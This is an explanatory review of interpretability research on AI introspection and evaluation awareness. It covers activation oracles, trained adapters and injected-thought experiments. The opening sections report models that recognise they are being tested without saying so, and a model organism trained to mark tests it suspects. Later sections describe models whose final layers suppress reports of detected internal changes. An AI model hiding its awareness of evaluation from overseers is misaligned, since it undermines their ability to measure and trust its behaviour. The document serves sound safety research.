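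The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did ask models whether they were being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports the institute's figures for two successive models. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested in 11.0% of cases without prompting and recognized tests in 12.5% when asked afterwards. For Opus 4.6, unprompted mentions fell to 2.3%, but recognition when asked rose to 45.5%. The newer model would have seemed less suspicious from its unprompted statements alone. A model's silence is therefore weak evidence of what it would answer if asked, and a decoder that finds more suspicion than the model volunteers may not find more than a question would.

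Decoding a model's activations and asking the model may not measure the same thing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a study of 37 open models in which the internal signal of being tested did not track the ability to detect tests. That ability depended largely on the benchmark's format.

Newer models don't all keep their suspicions to themselves. Anthropic measured stated and unstated suspicion in Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected organizations in April 2026. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report, lists the results for single turns of a conversation:

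| | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| No sign of suspicion | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Stated only | 0.8% |
| Internal signs and stated | 0.3% |

The internal readings showed clear suspicion in 6.8% of turns, and the model stated suspicion in 1.1%. Both happened in only 0.3% of turns, so the readings missed nearly three quarters of the turns in which the model stated its suspicion. That overlap is still about four times what we would expect if the two were unrelated.

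In its report on Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026), Anthropic says the model states suspicion significantly more than earlier models did. For Claude Mythos 5, released the same month, Anthropic reports significant rates of suspicion that the model doesn't always state. The gap between what a decoder finds and what a model states unprompted can therefore vary considerably between releases.

### A model that marks the tests it recognizes

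Donnelly and colleagues tried to create the missing ground truth by training Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents. The documents describe a fictional series of models that write the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training removed most of the talk about tests from the model's reasoning but kept the symbol, which then shows whether the model took each prompt for a test.

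How often the symbol appears depends strongly on what the model is told about its situation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5.0% of answers, but in 94.3% when the system prompt stated that this was an evaluation. When the prompt stated that it was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on all the benchmarks where the researchers tried this.

They then asked whether an activation oracle could predict the symbol. The oracle had learned to read the original model, so it couldn't know what the symbol meant. They scored it by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen answer with the symbol as more suspicious than one without, so 0.5 is chance. The other methods were linear probes and the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens that approximates the effect of the remaining layers:

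| Method | Median score on four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 0.632 |
| Best linear probe | 0.661 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.717 |

None of these is reliable enough to judge single answers, and the scores are somewhat inflated because each comes from the best of several versions of a method. The oracle's score comes from the best of 18 combinations of wording and layer. The untrained model reached 0.580 when selected the same way, so training the oracle added little. The oracle's highest benchmark score was 0.716, but in that benchmark the first word of the prompt is almost enough to predict whether the symbol will appear. Its second-highest was 0.702, and on the Triggers benchmark it scored 0.517, about the same as guessing.

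The oracle's failure may be partly due to how it was scored, which depended on whether the model had written the symbol. The symbol appeared on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but rarely on harmful requests. Across prompts, it correlated with the original model's remarks that something looked like a test question, and hardly at all with remarks that someone might be evaluating its behavior. The oracle was asked whether the model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", which is broader than what the symbol seems to track. An oracle that correctly detected the model's suspicion that a harmful request was a test would lose points if the model hadn't written the symbol.

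The oracle can't outscore the model on this test, because the model's own output defines the right answer. The model can also describe the rule for using the symbol when asked. To compare the two directly, researchers would ask the model about individual prompts, in the same words they used with the oracle, and score both sets of answers against the symbol.

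## How much of the decoder's skill was already in the model?

Trained decoders usually describe activations much better than untrained ones, but it is hard to tell what the training contributed. A LoRA adapter for a large model can have millions of parameters, which is enough to teach the model something new about activations, but training may only get the model used to an unfamiliar kind of input. Pepper and colleagues limited what training could contribute by freezing the whole language model and training only a simple function that changes the activation vector before the model receives it.

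### Training 4,097 numbers

The function is

f(h) = αh + b

Here α is a single number that scales the vector, and b, the bias, is a fixed vector added to every input. The result replaces X at the bottom of the model in the question "What is the meaning of 'X'?", and the model writes the answer. Training adjusts α and b to make a known description more probable. Activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 numbers, so α and b together contain 4,097.

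Pepper and colleagues used two kinds of vectors with known descriptions. The first kind is directions from sparse autoencoders, which come with labels written by another language model. The second kind represents topics. They ran Llama on prompts such as "Tell me about factorials" for 49,637 Wikipedia topics, took an activation from layer 19 for each topic, and subtracted the average over all topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about 17 descriptions of each topic.

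The table compares adapters of different sizes on autoencoder directions that were not in the training data. A loss of L means the model typically gives the next token of the right description a probability of e⁻ᴸ.

| What training can adjust | Trained numbers | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 4.83 | 0.8% |
| Scale only | 1 | 4.54 | 1.1% |
| Scale and bias | 4,097 | 1.79 | 17% |
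| Scale, bias and a rank-64 matrix | 528,000 | 1.62 | 20% |
| A full matrix and bias | 16.8 million | 1.74 | 17% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the first 4,097 numbers. The full matrix has about 4,000 times as many but performs only slightly better, because it partly memorizes its training examples, on which its loss falls to 0.64.

For the topics, there is a more concrete measure. A separate model compares each description with all the topics, and the description counts as correct if the right topic is the closest match. Every method got six attempts per vector, at different scales, and the best one counted:

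| Method | Right topic ranked first | Right topic in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained SelfIE | 1.3% | 17.2% |
| Scale and bias | 79.4% | 97.9% |
| A full matrix and bias | 93.7% | 99.6% |

None of the tested topics had appeared in training. The source prompts name the topic, so the test measures text inversion and provides little evidence about hidden states. It still helps show where the decoder's skill comes from, because the decoder has to turn the vector into the right words.

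### Why the adapter can't contain the answers

The small adapter has too little room for a list of answers. If each of its numbers takes up 16 bits, it can hold

4,097 × 16 ≈ 66,000 bits

Picking out one topic among 49,637 takes log₂ 49,637 ≈ 15.6 bits, so a list that gives the topic for every vector needs

49,637 × 15.6 ≈ 774,000 bits

That is nearly twelve times what the adapter can hold, even without counting the wording of any description. A list of training topics would also not help with new topics.

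This calculation rules out a lookup table but not a compact general rule, which might fit into 66,000 bits. The form of the function rules out most such rules. Take the vectors h₁ and h₂ for two topics, say factorials and the Riemann hypothesis. After the adapter, the difference between them is

f(h₁) − f(h₂) = α(h₁ − h₂)

The adapter applies the same scaling and bias to an activation about factorials as to one about the Riemann hypothesis. The bias cancels when one result is subtracted from the other, so the two inputs to the frozen model differ in the same direction as the original activations did, and only the length of the difference has changed. If the model describes each topic correctly, its own weights must connect that difference to the right words.

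We can't say the same of the full matrix, which could store the whole list many times over and can turn every direction into a different one. Its results on new topics show that it learned something general, but that may include translating activations into a form the model can interpret more easily.

Changing the model's weights instead of its input seems to help only slightly more. Pepper and colleagues trained activation oracles with a small LoRA adapter on the same data. On one set of autoencoder directions, they tested each description by having the model write text to match it and checking whether the direction became active. Texts written from the LoRA decoder's descriptions activated the direction 62.3% of the time, compared with 59.2% for the 4,097 numbers.

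Some descriptions are better than the labels the adapter learned from. For example, 51 directions shared the label "The assistant should complete a code snippet". For one of them, texts written to match this label activated the direction only 2% of the time. With a larger adapter of about 135,000 numbers, the trained decoder described the same direction as "Event listener and callback function definitions in code", and texts written to match this description always activated it. With Llama-3.3-70B, the decoder's descriptions averaged 69.7%, compared with 50.0% for the original labels and 60.4% for the best of the labels and their paraphrases. Pepper and colleagues point out that a trained function can average out errors in individual labels, much as a fitted line can be more accurate than the measurements it was fitted to. Averaging can remove noise, but the specific meaning of a badly labelled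 direction still has to come from the vector and the frozen model.

### What the bias contributes

The bias accounts for most of the improvement in the first table:

(4.54 − 1.79) / (4.83 − 1.62) ≈ 0.86

The bias is the same for every input, so it can't carry any information about a particular vector. It can still lower the loss, because the loss covers every token of the description, including those that depend only on the style of the labels. An untrained model that starts a long dictionary definition has a higher loss even if it has the right concept.

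To see what training had stored in the bias, Pepper and colleagues gave the adapter a vector of zeros, so the model received only b. An adapter trained on autoencoder labels then produced "references to specific locations and their characteristics", and one trained on Wikipedia topics produced "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin". Both outputs are typical of the answers each adapter was trained to give, although there was no input to describe.

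In another experiment, they wrote all the training labels in capitals and varied the scale of the vector relative to the bias:

| Scale of the vector | Answers in capitals | Matching texts that activate the direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 12.6% |
| 1.3 | 99.4% | 40.7% |
| 2.1 | 80.1% | 42.8% |
| 5.5 | 1.4% | 24.6% |

When the bias dominates, the answers have the right style but often contain little information about the vector. They lose that style and become less accurate when the vector dominates. The bias therefore seems to work like an instruction about what kind of answer to give.

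Learning a style of answer can't explain the results on topics. A decoder that gave the same answer every time would be right for about one topic in 50,000, whereas the trained decoder was right for 79% of them. But knowing what kind of answer to give clearly helps. An adapter of the same form trained only on autoencoder labels ranked the right topic first 8% to 9% of the time, presumably because most of those labels describe broad categories and so its answers were too general to identify a topic. It still placed the right topic in the top 100 for more than 40% of the vectors, compared with 17% for the untrained model.

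The argument also depends on the model. The small adapter ranked the right topic first 46.9% of the time with Gemma-2-9B, but only 8.3% with Qwen-2.5-7B. Adding a rank-64 matrix raised Qwen's result to 51.3%. Apparently Qwen can describe its activations precisely only after they are mapped to different directions, and the matrix that does this has too many parameters for the capacity argument to apply. Even so, the small adapter raised Qwen's top-100 result from 3.1% to 59.8%, so the frozen model could already interpret the vectors roughly.

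### From clean vectors to ordinary activations

If the adapter mostly teaches the model an input format, it should also work on vectors unlike those in its training. One small adapter trained on autoencoder directions from all 32 layers did slightly better than 32 separate ones, although it was given no information about which layer a vector came from. This could mean that a direction keeps much of its meaning from layer to layer. Pepper and colleagues also suggest a less interesting possibility, that the bias mainly steers the model towards suitable answers, which are the same for every layer.

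They then applied the adapter trained on topics to ordinary activations, using the questions with an unstated middle step, such as where the author of *The Republic* was born. Training raised the share of questions for which the decoder ever named the missing person or thing from 56% to 91%. On questions where both versions succeeded, 4.26% of the trained decoder's outputs contained the name, eleven times the untrained decoder's share.

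The adapter had never seen such questions, so the frozen model must have supplied the name. But the activation may have contained only "author of *The Republic*", in which case Llama could have worked out "Plato" while writing the description. Karvonen and colleagues warn that an expressive decoder may draw a conclusion that the target model never reached. Freezing the weights doesn't prevent this, because the frozen model is a capable language model.

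Larger models should be better decoders if the model supplies most of the skill. Pepper and colleagues tested this on four Qwen-2.5 models with full-matrix adapters, and accuracy averaged over the middle layers rose steadily from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Adapter size usually grew with model size, but the 14-billion and 32-billion models have activations of the same length and so used adapters of the same size. The larger of the two did better on average over the middle layers, but at its best layer it ranked the right topic first 32.3% of the time, compared with 39.9% for the smaller model. The effect of model size is therefore less clear than the overall trend suggests.

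These results are evidence that models, especially Llama, can already interpret activations, but not that they already have a route for activations to reach that ability. As with untrained decoding, someone has to move the vector to the model's input. Here they also have to add a specially trained bias and, for the topics, subtract the average of 49,637 prompts.

### Are models better at explaining themselves?

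If the target model already has most of the skill, a decoder made from it should do better than one made from another model. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* tests this directly. Its version of the privileged access hypothesis is that a model trained to explain its own internal computations does so more accurately than other models trained to explain those same computations.

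The researchers trained several models to describe autoencoder directions from Llama-3.1-8B, then tested them on 1,550 new directions and on whole activations. For Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, they also trained a matrix for each layer to convert the target's vectors. The first results column below gives a language model's rating of how closely each description matches the existing label. The second gives how well the descriptions predict where a vector is active in a text. Both are out of 100. The last column compares the models' activations on the same text.

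| Decoder | New directions | Whole activations | Similarity to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target itself | 76.2 | 49.7 | Same model |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 96.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 85.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, activations aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no alignment beforehand | 63.9 | 12.6 | Not given |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 0.1% |
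| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 40.1 | 43.3 | Same model |

The target is clearly better at explaining itself than Qwen or the much larger Llama-3.1-70B are at explaining it. But Llama-3-8B, a separate model with the same architecture and similar training, does just as well as the target, even though it can't have any special access to the target's states. It shares the target's way of representing things, and across the table, decoders whose activations are more similar to the target's generally do better.

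In one version, the researchers first trained the 70-billion-parameter model's conversion matrices to make the target's activations on ordinary text resemble the model's own. This alignment step raised the model's score on whole activations from 12.6 to 33.8, so much of its disadvantage came from the mismatch between its activations and the target's.

A smaller test with Gemma-2-9B as the target gives even less support to the idea that a model is especially good at decoding its own activations. Gemma-2-9B scored 43.5 on its own directions, while its instruction-tuned version scored 57.1 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5. The researchers attribute the instruction-tuned version's higher score to abilities added by the tuning, which they say mattered more than a perfect match of activations.

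On whole activations, the untrained target scored 43.3, twice the trained Qwen decoder's score, and training raised this by only 6.4 points. The comparison favors the untrained model, because its score counts the best of five scales for each vector. Still, the model seems to have had much of the skill needed for this test before training. Training made a far larger difference for new autoencoder directions, partly because it taught the decoder how the labels are usually worded.

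The target also needed fewer examples than Qwen to learn. With 0.8% of the training directions, it reached 71% of its final score on new directions and 89% on whole activations. Qwen reached 35% and 46%. We would expect this if the target mainly has to learn the task, while Qwen also has to learn how the target represents things. But 0.8% is still 1,024 labelled directions per layer, or about 32,000 in all, so these results don't show that a few examples are enough.

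In a second task, decoders predicted how patching an activation would change the target's answer. For example, the target reads a sentence about Paris, and the researchers patch in an activation from a similar sentence about Rome. With Qwen3-8B as the target, Qwen's predictions matched the outcome exactly in 64.0% of cases and Llama's in 54.1%. Qwen still scored 59.9% when it was trained without the activation, which is higher than Llama scored with it. Much of Qwen's advantage must therefore come from something other than reading the activation, such as its tendency to answer questions the way the target does.

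Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but is not universal or reliable. One negative result they cite is that models predicted their own sampling temperature (a setting for how random their word choices are) no better than they predicted other models' temperatures. The results for trained decoders fit the narrower claim that a model is a good starting point for a decoder of its own activations because they need little translation.

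### Decoders from another family

If translation is the main obstacle, enough training should let a decoder from a different family catch up. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a system in which one decoder interprets activations from several unrelated models. An adapter turns each activation into a series of vectors that the decoder can take as input. The adapter first learns to reconstruct the source text while the decoder stays frozen. Then the adapter and a LoRA on the decoder are trained together to answer questions about the text.

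For activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the table compares decoders by how close their answers are in meaning to the right ones:

| Decoder | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained the same way | 0.379 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.323 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.369 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.368 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.388 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with untrained SelfIE | −0.136 |

A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, half the size of the target, decoded the target's activations almost as well as the target itself did, and the largest Qwen decoder did slightly better. The 4-billion-parameter model also interpreted activations from Gemma and Yi models, scoring between 0.354 and 0.377. Using a model to decode its own activations usually worked a little better than using a different model, but the researchers describe the two approaches as largely comparable.

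Differences in the tasks and in the effort spent on translation may explain why this seems to contradict the large gap between Qwen and Llama in the previous experiment. The shared decoder was trained on 469,000 text-reconstruction examples and 950,000 questions and answers. Its standard adapter has 241 million parameters, about 59,000 times as many as the small adapter for Llama. An adapter of this size can learn a great deal about the target's activations, so the capacity argument doesn't apply to it.

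The researchers also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The decoder alone did poorly, and adding an adapter with random weights didn't help. An adapter that had only learned to reconstruct text gave a modest improvement. When they kept the decoder's LoRA but removed the activation input, the decoder still classified fairly well but was much worse at recovering facts and summarizing the text. It had evidently learned what answers to expect, but needed the adapter for information about the particular input.

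The LoRA can be reused for another target model. The researchers trained one on Llama's activations, froze it and trained only a new adapter for activations from Qwen3-4B. This scored 0.347, about the same as the 0.344 they got by training everything for Qwen. Reusing a LoRA trained on Qwen's activations for Llama scored 0.346, compared with 0.369 when they trained everything for Llama. Most of what the decoder learns about answering such questions therefore doesn't depend on which model's activations it receives.

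When a decoder from a different model family than the target succeeds, this shows that the target's activations contain the information and that training can translate them. It can't reveal a route inside the target, because the decoder is a separate model. The decoder may also have used only the text. The questions are about short passages, and the adapter is first trained to reconstruct those passages, so the decoder could recover the text from the activations and answer from that. This kind of text inversion would work across families too.

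Capable language models can generally turn representations into words. A decoder built from the target has a further advantage, because the target's activations are already in roughly the right form for it to read. This can greatly reduce the training the decoder needs without giving the target any knowledge of its own states in ordinary use.

### Do oracles work by introspection?

None of this explains how a decoder uses the activation. In the online discussion of activation oracles, one commenter suggested that the oracles might work by a kind of introspection. An activation from a model playing a deceptive character could make deceptive concepts more active in the oracle itself. The oracle would then only need to detect that these concepts were unusually active and report them. The commenter argued that this strategy would be available from the start of training and would be simpler than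 developing a separate internal classifier for every possible direction.

The idea would help explain why similar activations make such a difference. A vector from the target can have much the same effect inside a copy of the target, but probably not inside an unrelated model unless an adapter translates it first.

The commenter then ran a quick test on the oracle for Qwen3-8B, comparing its internal state when it described a model playing an honest assistant with its state when it described another character, such as a pirate. The commenter used the logit lens to convert the difference at each layer into the 100 most favoured tokens, and a program counted how many matched a set of about 20 words for the character, such as "ahoy", "parrot" and "treasure". If the activation first pushes the oracle into the character's way of thinking, these words should appear in early layers and fade later.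 Instead, they seemed to become more common in later layers, which the commenter took as evidence against the idea.

This result is weak evidence. The commenter called the test very crude and noted that perhaps half the words had no single token, in which case the program could have missed them. The logit lens also works poorly on early layers, whose vectors aren't yet in the form the model uses to choose its next word. A pirate concept could be strongly active there without making "ahoy" a likely token. The words should also become more prominent in the late layers of any oracle about to answer "pirate", however it reached that answer.

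A more direct test would give the oracle the same activations but ask it to write about something unrelated. The idea would be more plausible if the text became more pirate-like and the effect was strongest for the activations the oracle identifies correctly. Even then, the oracle would be detecting a change in its own state caused by a researcher inserting a vector. The target model could have the same ability and still never use it on the states that arise in its own processing.

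## What can untrained models say about states placed inside them?

To test whether a model can report on its own activations, researchers can put a known state into it and ask about that state. For example, they can inject a vector that represents bread while the model reads an unrelated prompt, then ask whether it notices anything. The text is the same with or without the vector, so nobody could get the answer by reading the prompt. The model also has to use the injected information in its answer without the help of Patchscopes or a trained decoder.

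Injection is therefore the closest test we have of whether a model already has a route from its internal states to its self-reports. The researcher changes the activations, so the answers are not strictly native self-reports, but the weights are unchanged and nobody has trained the model for the task.

But an answer can depend on an injected state without showing much self-knowledge. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. Injecting a vector for "bread" makes that word more likely in almost any sentence. If a model begins "I am thinking about" and the vector leads it to add "bread", the sentence meets both conditions.

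Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, adds two requirements. The state's influence on the report must not pass through text the model has already written, and the model must register the state internally before putting it into words. Lindsey doesn't show this internal step directly, but tests for it by asking the model whether it detects an injected thought. There is no obvious reason why injecting a vector for bread would make the model answer "yes" to that question.

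### Asking Claude about injected thoughts

Lindsey tested nine Claude models, of which Opus 4.1 was the newest. To get a vector for a word, Lindsey recorded the activation at the end of a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words. In the test prompt, a researcher told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into it and would do so in half the trials. After an "Ok" from the model, the researcher asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. The injection started just before this question and continued while the model answered.

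A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept and reported an injected thought before mentioning that concept. The order matters because a model that has already mentioned the concept can infer the injection from its own text. In one trial, the model denied detecting anything, wrote that its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported an injected thought.

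Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. With that result, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%, which is still far below 20%.

Most trials still failed. The model often denied detecting anything, and sometimes the denial showed the influence of the vector. After an injection of "ocean", for instance, it added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Very strong injections made it stray from the question or write gibberish.

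To test whether the model claims to detect a thought because this is the easiest way to start talking about bread, Lindsey told it that it could talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. The detection rate was still 18%. The explanation in the prompt seems to matter more. When Lindsey left it out and asked, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% of trials without one, but only 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had recognized the concept.

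### When an injection makes "yes" more likely

A model could pass the yes-or-no test without detecting anything if injections made it more inclined to say yes. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found this bias towards yes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by comparing the scores the model gives to "YES" and "NO" as its next token. "NO" led by 3.96 without an injection, and "YES" gained 3.19 with the strongest injection at layer 0. After they corrected for the model's usual preference for "NO", detection accuracy was 97.3%.

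But "YES" gained 3.22 on factual questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on factual questions and on questions about injection were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999. The shift was also too small to change the typical answer to questions about injection, where "NO" still led by 0.77 on average.

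Lindsey had run a similar control on Opus 4.1 and found that the model did not answer yes to unrelated questions more often. The larger model may be different, but the control may also have been too easy. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two very large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and also found little bias on plain factual questions. They then tried questions closer to the original, such as whether the researcher had injected a thought into another model, whether the researcher had given the model the feeling of having hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

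At many layers, an injection made the model as likely to say "yes" about another model as about itself. Even in one of the better settings, Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands 29% of the time and accepted the story about the cow 16.3% of the time. It said "yes" to the real question more often than that, so some sensitivity to the injection remains after allowing for the bias. But the raw rate of "yes" answers clearly overstates that sensitivity, and a control question about breathing underwater can fail to reveal a bias that only appears when the question is about strange experiences.

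### Noticing a disturbance without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald also found that models often detected an injection without correctly naming the injected concept. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its usable responses, but at no layer did it name the right concept in more than 13.9%. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. If the models had partial access to the content, we would expect their wrong guesses to be related to the injected concept.

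The timing supports the same conclusion. When the injection stopped at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection had been in a middle or late layer. Wrong guesses usually appeared about 12 words into a response, while correct ones came later, after about 43 words in one setting. Plausibly, the model detects a disturbance and starts guessing, and the vector, if it is still active, eventually makes it produce the right word. Some of Opus 4.1's successes could combine real detection with a concept name that the vector produced in this way.

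In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) made it harder for an injected concept to push the model directly towards an answer. They injected the concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, and removed the vector before asking anything, so the injection could affect the model's answers only through the stored results of that processing. To identify the concept, the model had to give its number in a shuffled list of nine, so a push towards the concept's word would have helped little.

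With the best of 24 prompts, a logit lens readout at layer 62 of 64 identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". These results do not come from the model's final answers. Lederman and Mahowald object that such a result shows only that the effects of an injection persist, not that the model recognizes them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. The remaining effects of injecting "death" could make that item stand out in the list without the model representing anything about its own state.

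### A default "no"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced part of how an injected disturbance leads Gemma 3 27B to answer "yes". They used transcoders, which break down the computation of a model's MLP blocks into many separate features. Some late features, which they call gates, are active in normal processing and promote the answer "No". An injection activates many weaker features in the layers just after it, and together these suppress the gates.

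When they injected a concept but reset the gates to their normal values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied gate values from a run with an injection into a run without one, the model reported detecting a thought in up to 25.1% of cases. The unmodified model therefore already has a causal route from a state to a word, though the route mainly conveys that something is unusual. As in Qwen, naming the concept depends on largely different parts of the model.

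The ability to detect injected thoughts seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before that training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection and about as often in trials with one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers published versions from each stage of training, the ability appeared only after the stage in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Those pairs weren't about injection. Lindsey likewise found that Claude models without assistant training correctly detected injected thoughts no more often than they raised false alarms.

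The same training may also make models deny what they detect. Macar and colleagues removed the direction that controls refusals from Gemma's activations. At a moderate injection strength, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The gates still worked, so the default "No" isn't just a refusal. Removing this direction changes the model, but the result makes it hard to argue that the original model lacked the information it needed.

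Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got a similar improvement by changing only the prompt. When they asked their Qwen model whether it detected an injected thought, it gave "yes" a probability of 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. They then added a document to the prompt that explains how a model could access its earlier states and includes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one. A researcher who had tried only the first prompt would have concluded that the model couldn't detect injected thoughts.

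The logit lens suggests that the answer is lost in the last few layers. With an injection, "yes" became much more likely from about layer 48, peaked around layers 58 to 62, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw the same pattern in trials where their models denied an injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times its normal value. On control questions, an injection lowered this ratio, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the pattern. Information about the injection got through most of the layers, but the last layers also help determine the answer, so it would be too strong to say that the model had decided on "yes" and then hid it.

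We don't know which prompt will bring out a model's ability to detect an injected concept. A vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" worked best with meaningless filler text, at 84% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.9% with the document that had helped Qwen. Injections also shifted Qwen's answers to some confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. Part of the effect may therefore come from the model becoming less sure of its answers.

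### What a probe finds and what the model answers

A model's answer may not reveal what its layers contain, so Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, measured both in eight open models of up to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered the models' activations at layer 16 and asked them whether their computation had changed. In the largest set of tests, which used 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs on two of the models, the models' reports ranked the altered run higher with a probability of about 0.5007, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

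A linear probe distinguished altered from unaltered runs at the same layer with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral-7B. At later layers, including Mistral's last, it made no errors on the 48 held-out examples. A copy of Qwen that Ferrara had trained to report such changes got everything right, which shows that the test could detect successful reporting.

Ferrara concludes that the failure is in the path from internal state to verbal report. Some information still reached the output. Qwen's answer to the yes-or-no question never varied, but its stated confidence was lower after a real change. This confidence separated altered from unaltered runs with a score of 0.647.

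The setup may have made reporting unusually hard. The alterations didn't represent any particular concept, and Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 rarely noticed random vectors, even strong ones. The models also had to answer in a fixed data format. Macar and colleagues found that a rigid format suppressed detection in Gemma, though not in the much larger Qwen3-235B. The result is good evidence that these models don't report such changes when asked this way, but weaker evidence that they have no way to report them.

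Asking a model where an injection occurred avoids the problem of a default "yes" or "no". Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked Llama which one it was. With the best settings, the model was right 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, although its yes-or-no answers had shown no sign of detection. This worked only for injections in early layers.

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) used a version of this task to follow a model through its training. The researchers chose OLMo 3 32B, which has 64 layers, because its developers published versions from many points in training. The prompt contains nine short sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly", and says that one or more may have been altered "from the inside". It ends with "Which sentence was altered?" and the start of an answer. The model's answer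 is the number from 1 to 9 to which it assigns the highest probability.

They alter one sentence by adding the same vector at each of its words:

h ← h + α · r · v

Here v is a direction of length 1, r is the typical length of an activation at that layer, and α is the strength. At the main setting, α = 4, so the added vector is four times as long as a typical activation. Half the tests used a direction for a concept, and half used a random direction. A linear probe trained on 288 labelled examples then predicted which sentence had been altered, using the layer 24 activation at the last token of the prompt.

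| Version of the model | Layer of the injection | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion training tokens | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

Guessing would be right one time in nine, or 11.1%, so the model's answers early in training are no better than chance, even though the location can be decoded almost perfectly from its activations at the position where it has to answer.

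That doesn't prove that a route was missing at this stage, because OLMo may not have understood the question. It had trained on only 8.4 billion tokens and went on to train on trillions. Asking it which sentence mentions a dog would help show whether it couldn't follow the prompt in general or specifically couldn't report the alteration.

Even before training, when the network's weights were random, a probe identified the location 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. Rubin and colleagues also tested three other random networks, this time without the instructions and the question. With a stronger injection at layer 6, a probe identified the altered sentence 31.5% of the time just after the list and 21.5% of the time after another 256 tokens. Without an injection, it scored 11.5% and 10.9% at the same two points.

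A randomly initialized network can't have learned to monitor itself, but its attention layers still carry the effects of changing a sentence to later positions, and those effects depend on where the sentence was. When the researchers blocked all attention to the altered sentence after the injection, no trace of the change remained at later positions. A probe's success at locating the altered sentence is therefore not evidence that the model can report the location, or even that it has learned to represent it.

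When the released model fails to report a state, this shows only that a particular injection, question and layer didn't lead to a correct answer, not that the model has no route from state to answer. With the injection at layer 6, the model missed the altered sentence in most trials, while a probe found it 83.1% of the time. A researcher who tried only that layer might conclude that the route was largely missing, but moving the injection to layer 0 raises the model's score to 89.6%. The comparison with the probe is also uneven, because the probe had hundreds of labelled examples and the model had none.

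OLMo can locate the altered sentence before any assistant training, whereas Gemma and the related OLMo model needed such training to give reliable yes-or-no answers. Choosing a sentence is probably easier because the model only has to pick the one that stands out, not decide whether anything unusual happened. Hahami and colleagues found that every attention head in the layer after an injection shifted its attention most strongly towards the altered sentence. The model might then favour that sentence's number whatever the question. Asking which sentence is longest, with the same injection in place, would test this.

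### From injected states to natural ones

Lindsey and Macar et al. both caution that injection is artificial, and that it is unclear how far the results apply to states that arise by themselves. An injected vector doesn't fit its context, and the model may be detecting that mismatch. *Can LLMs Introspect?* reports that models that detect injections can't reliably tell them from matched changes to the input text, which suggests that they respond to oddities in general. By contrast, a Taboo model's secret word is a normal part of its processing while it plays the game, so a mechanism that responds to disturbances would not detect it.

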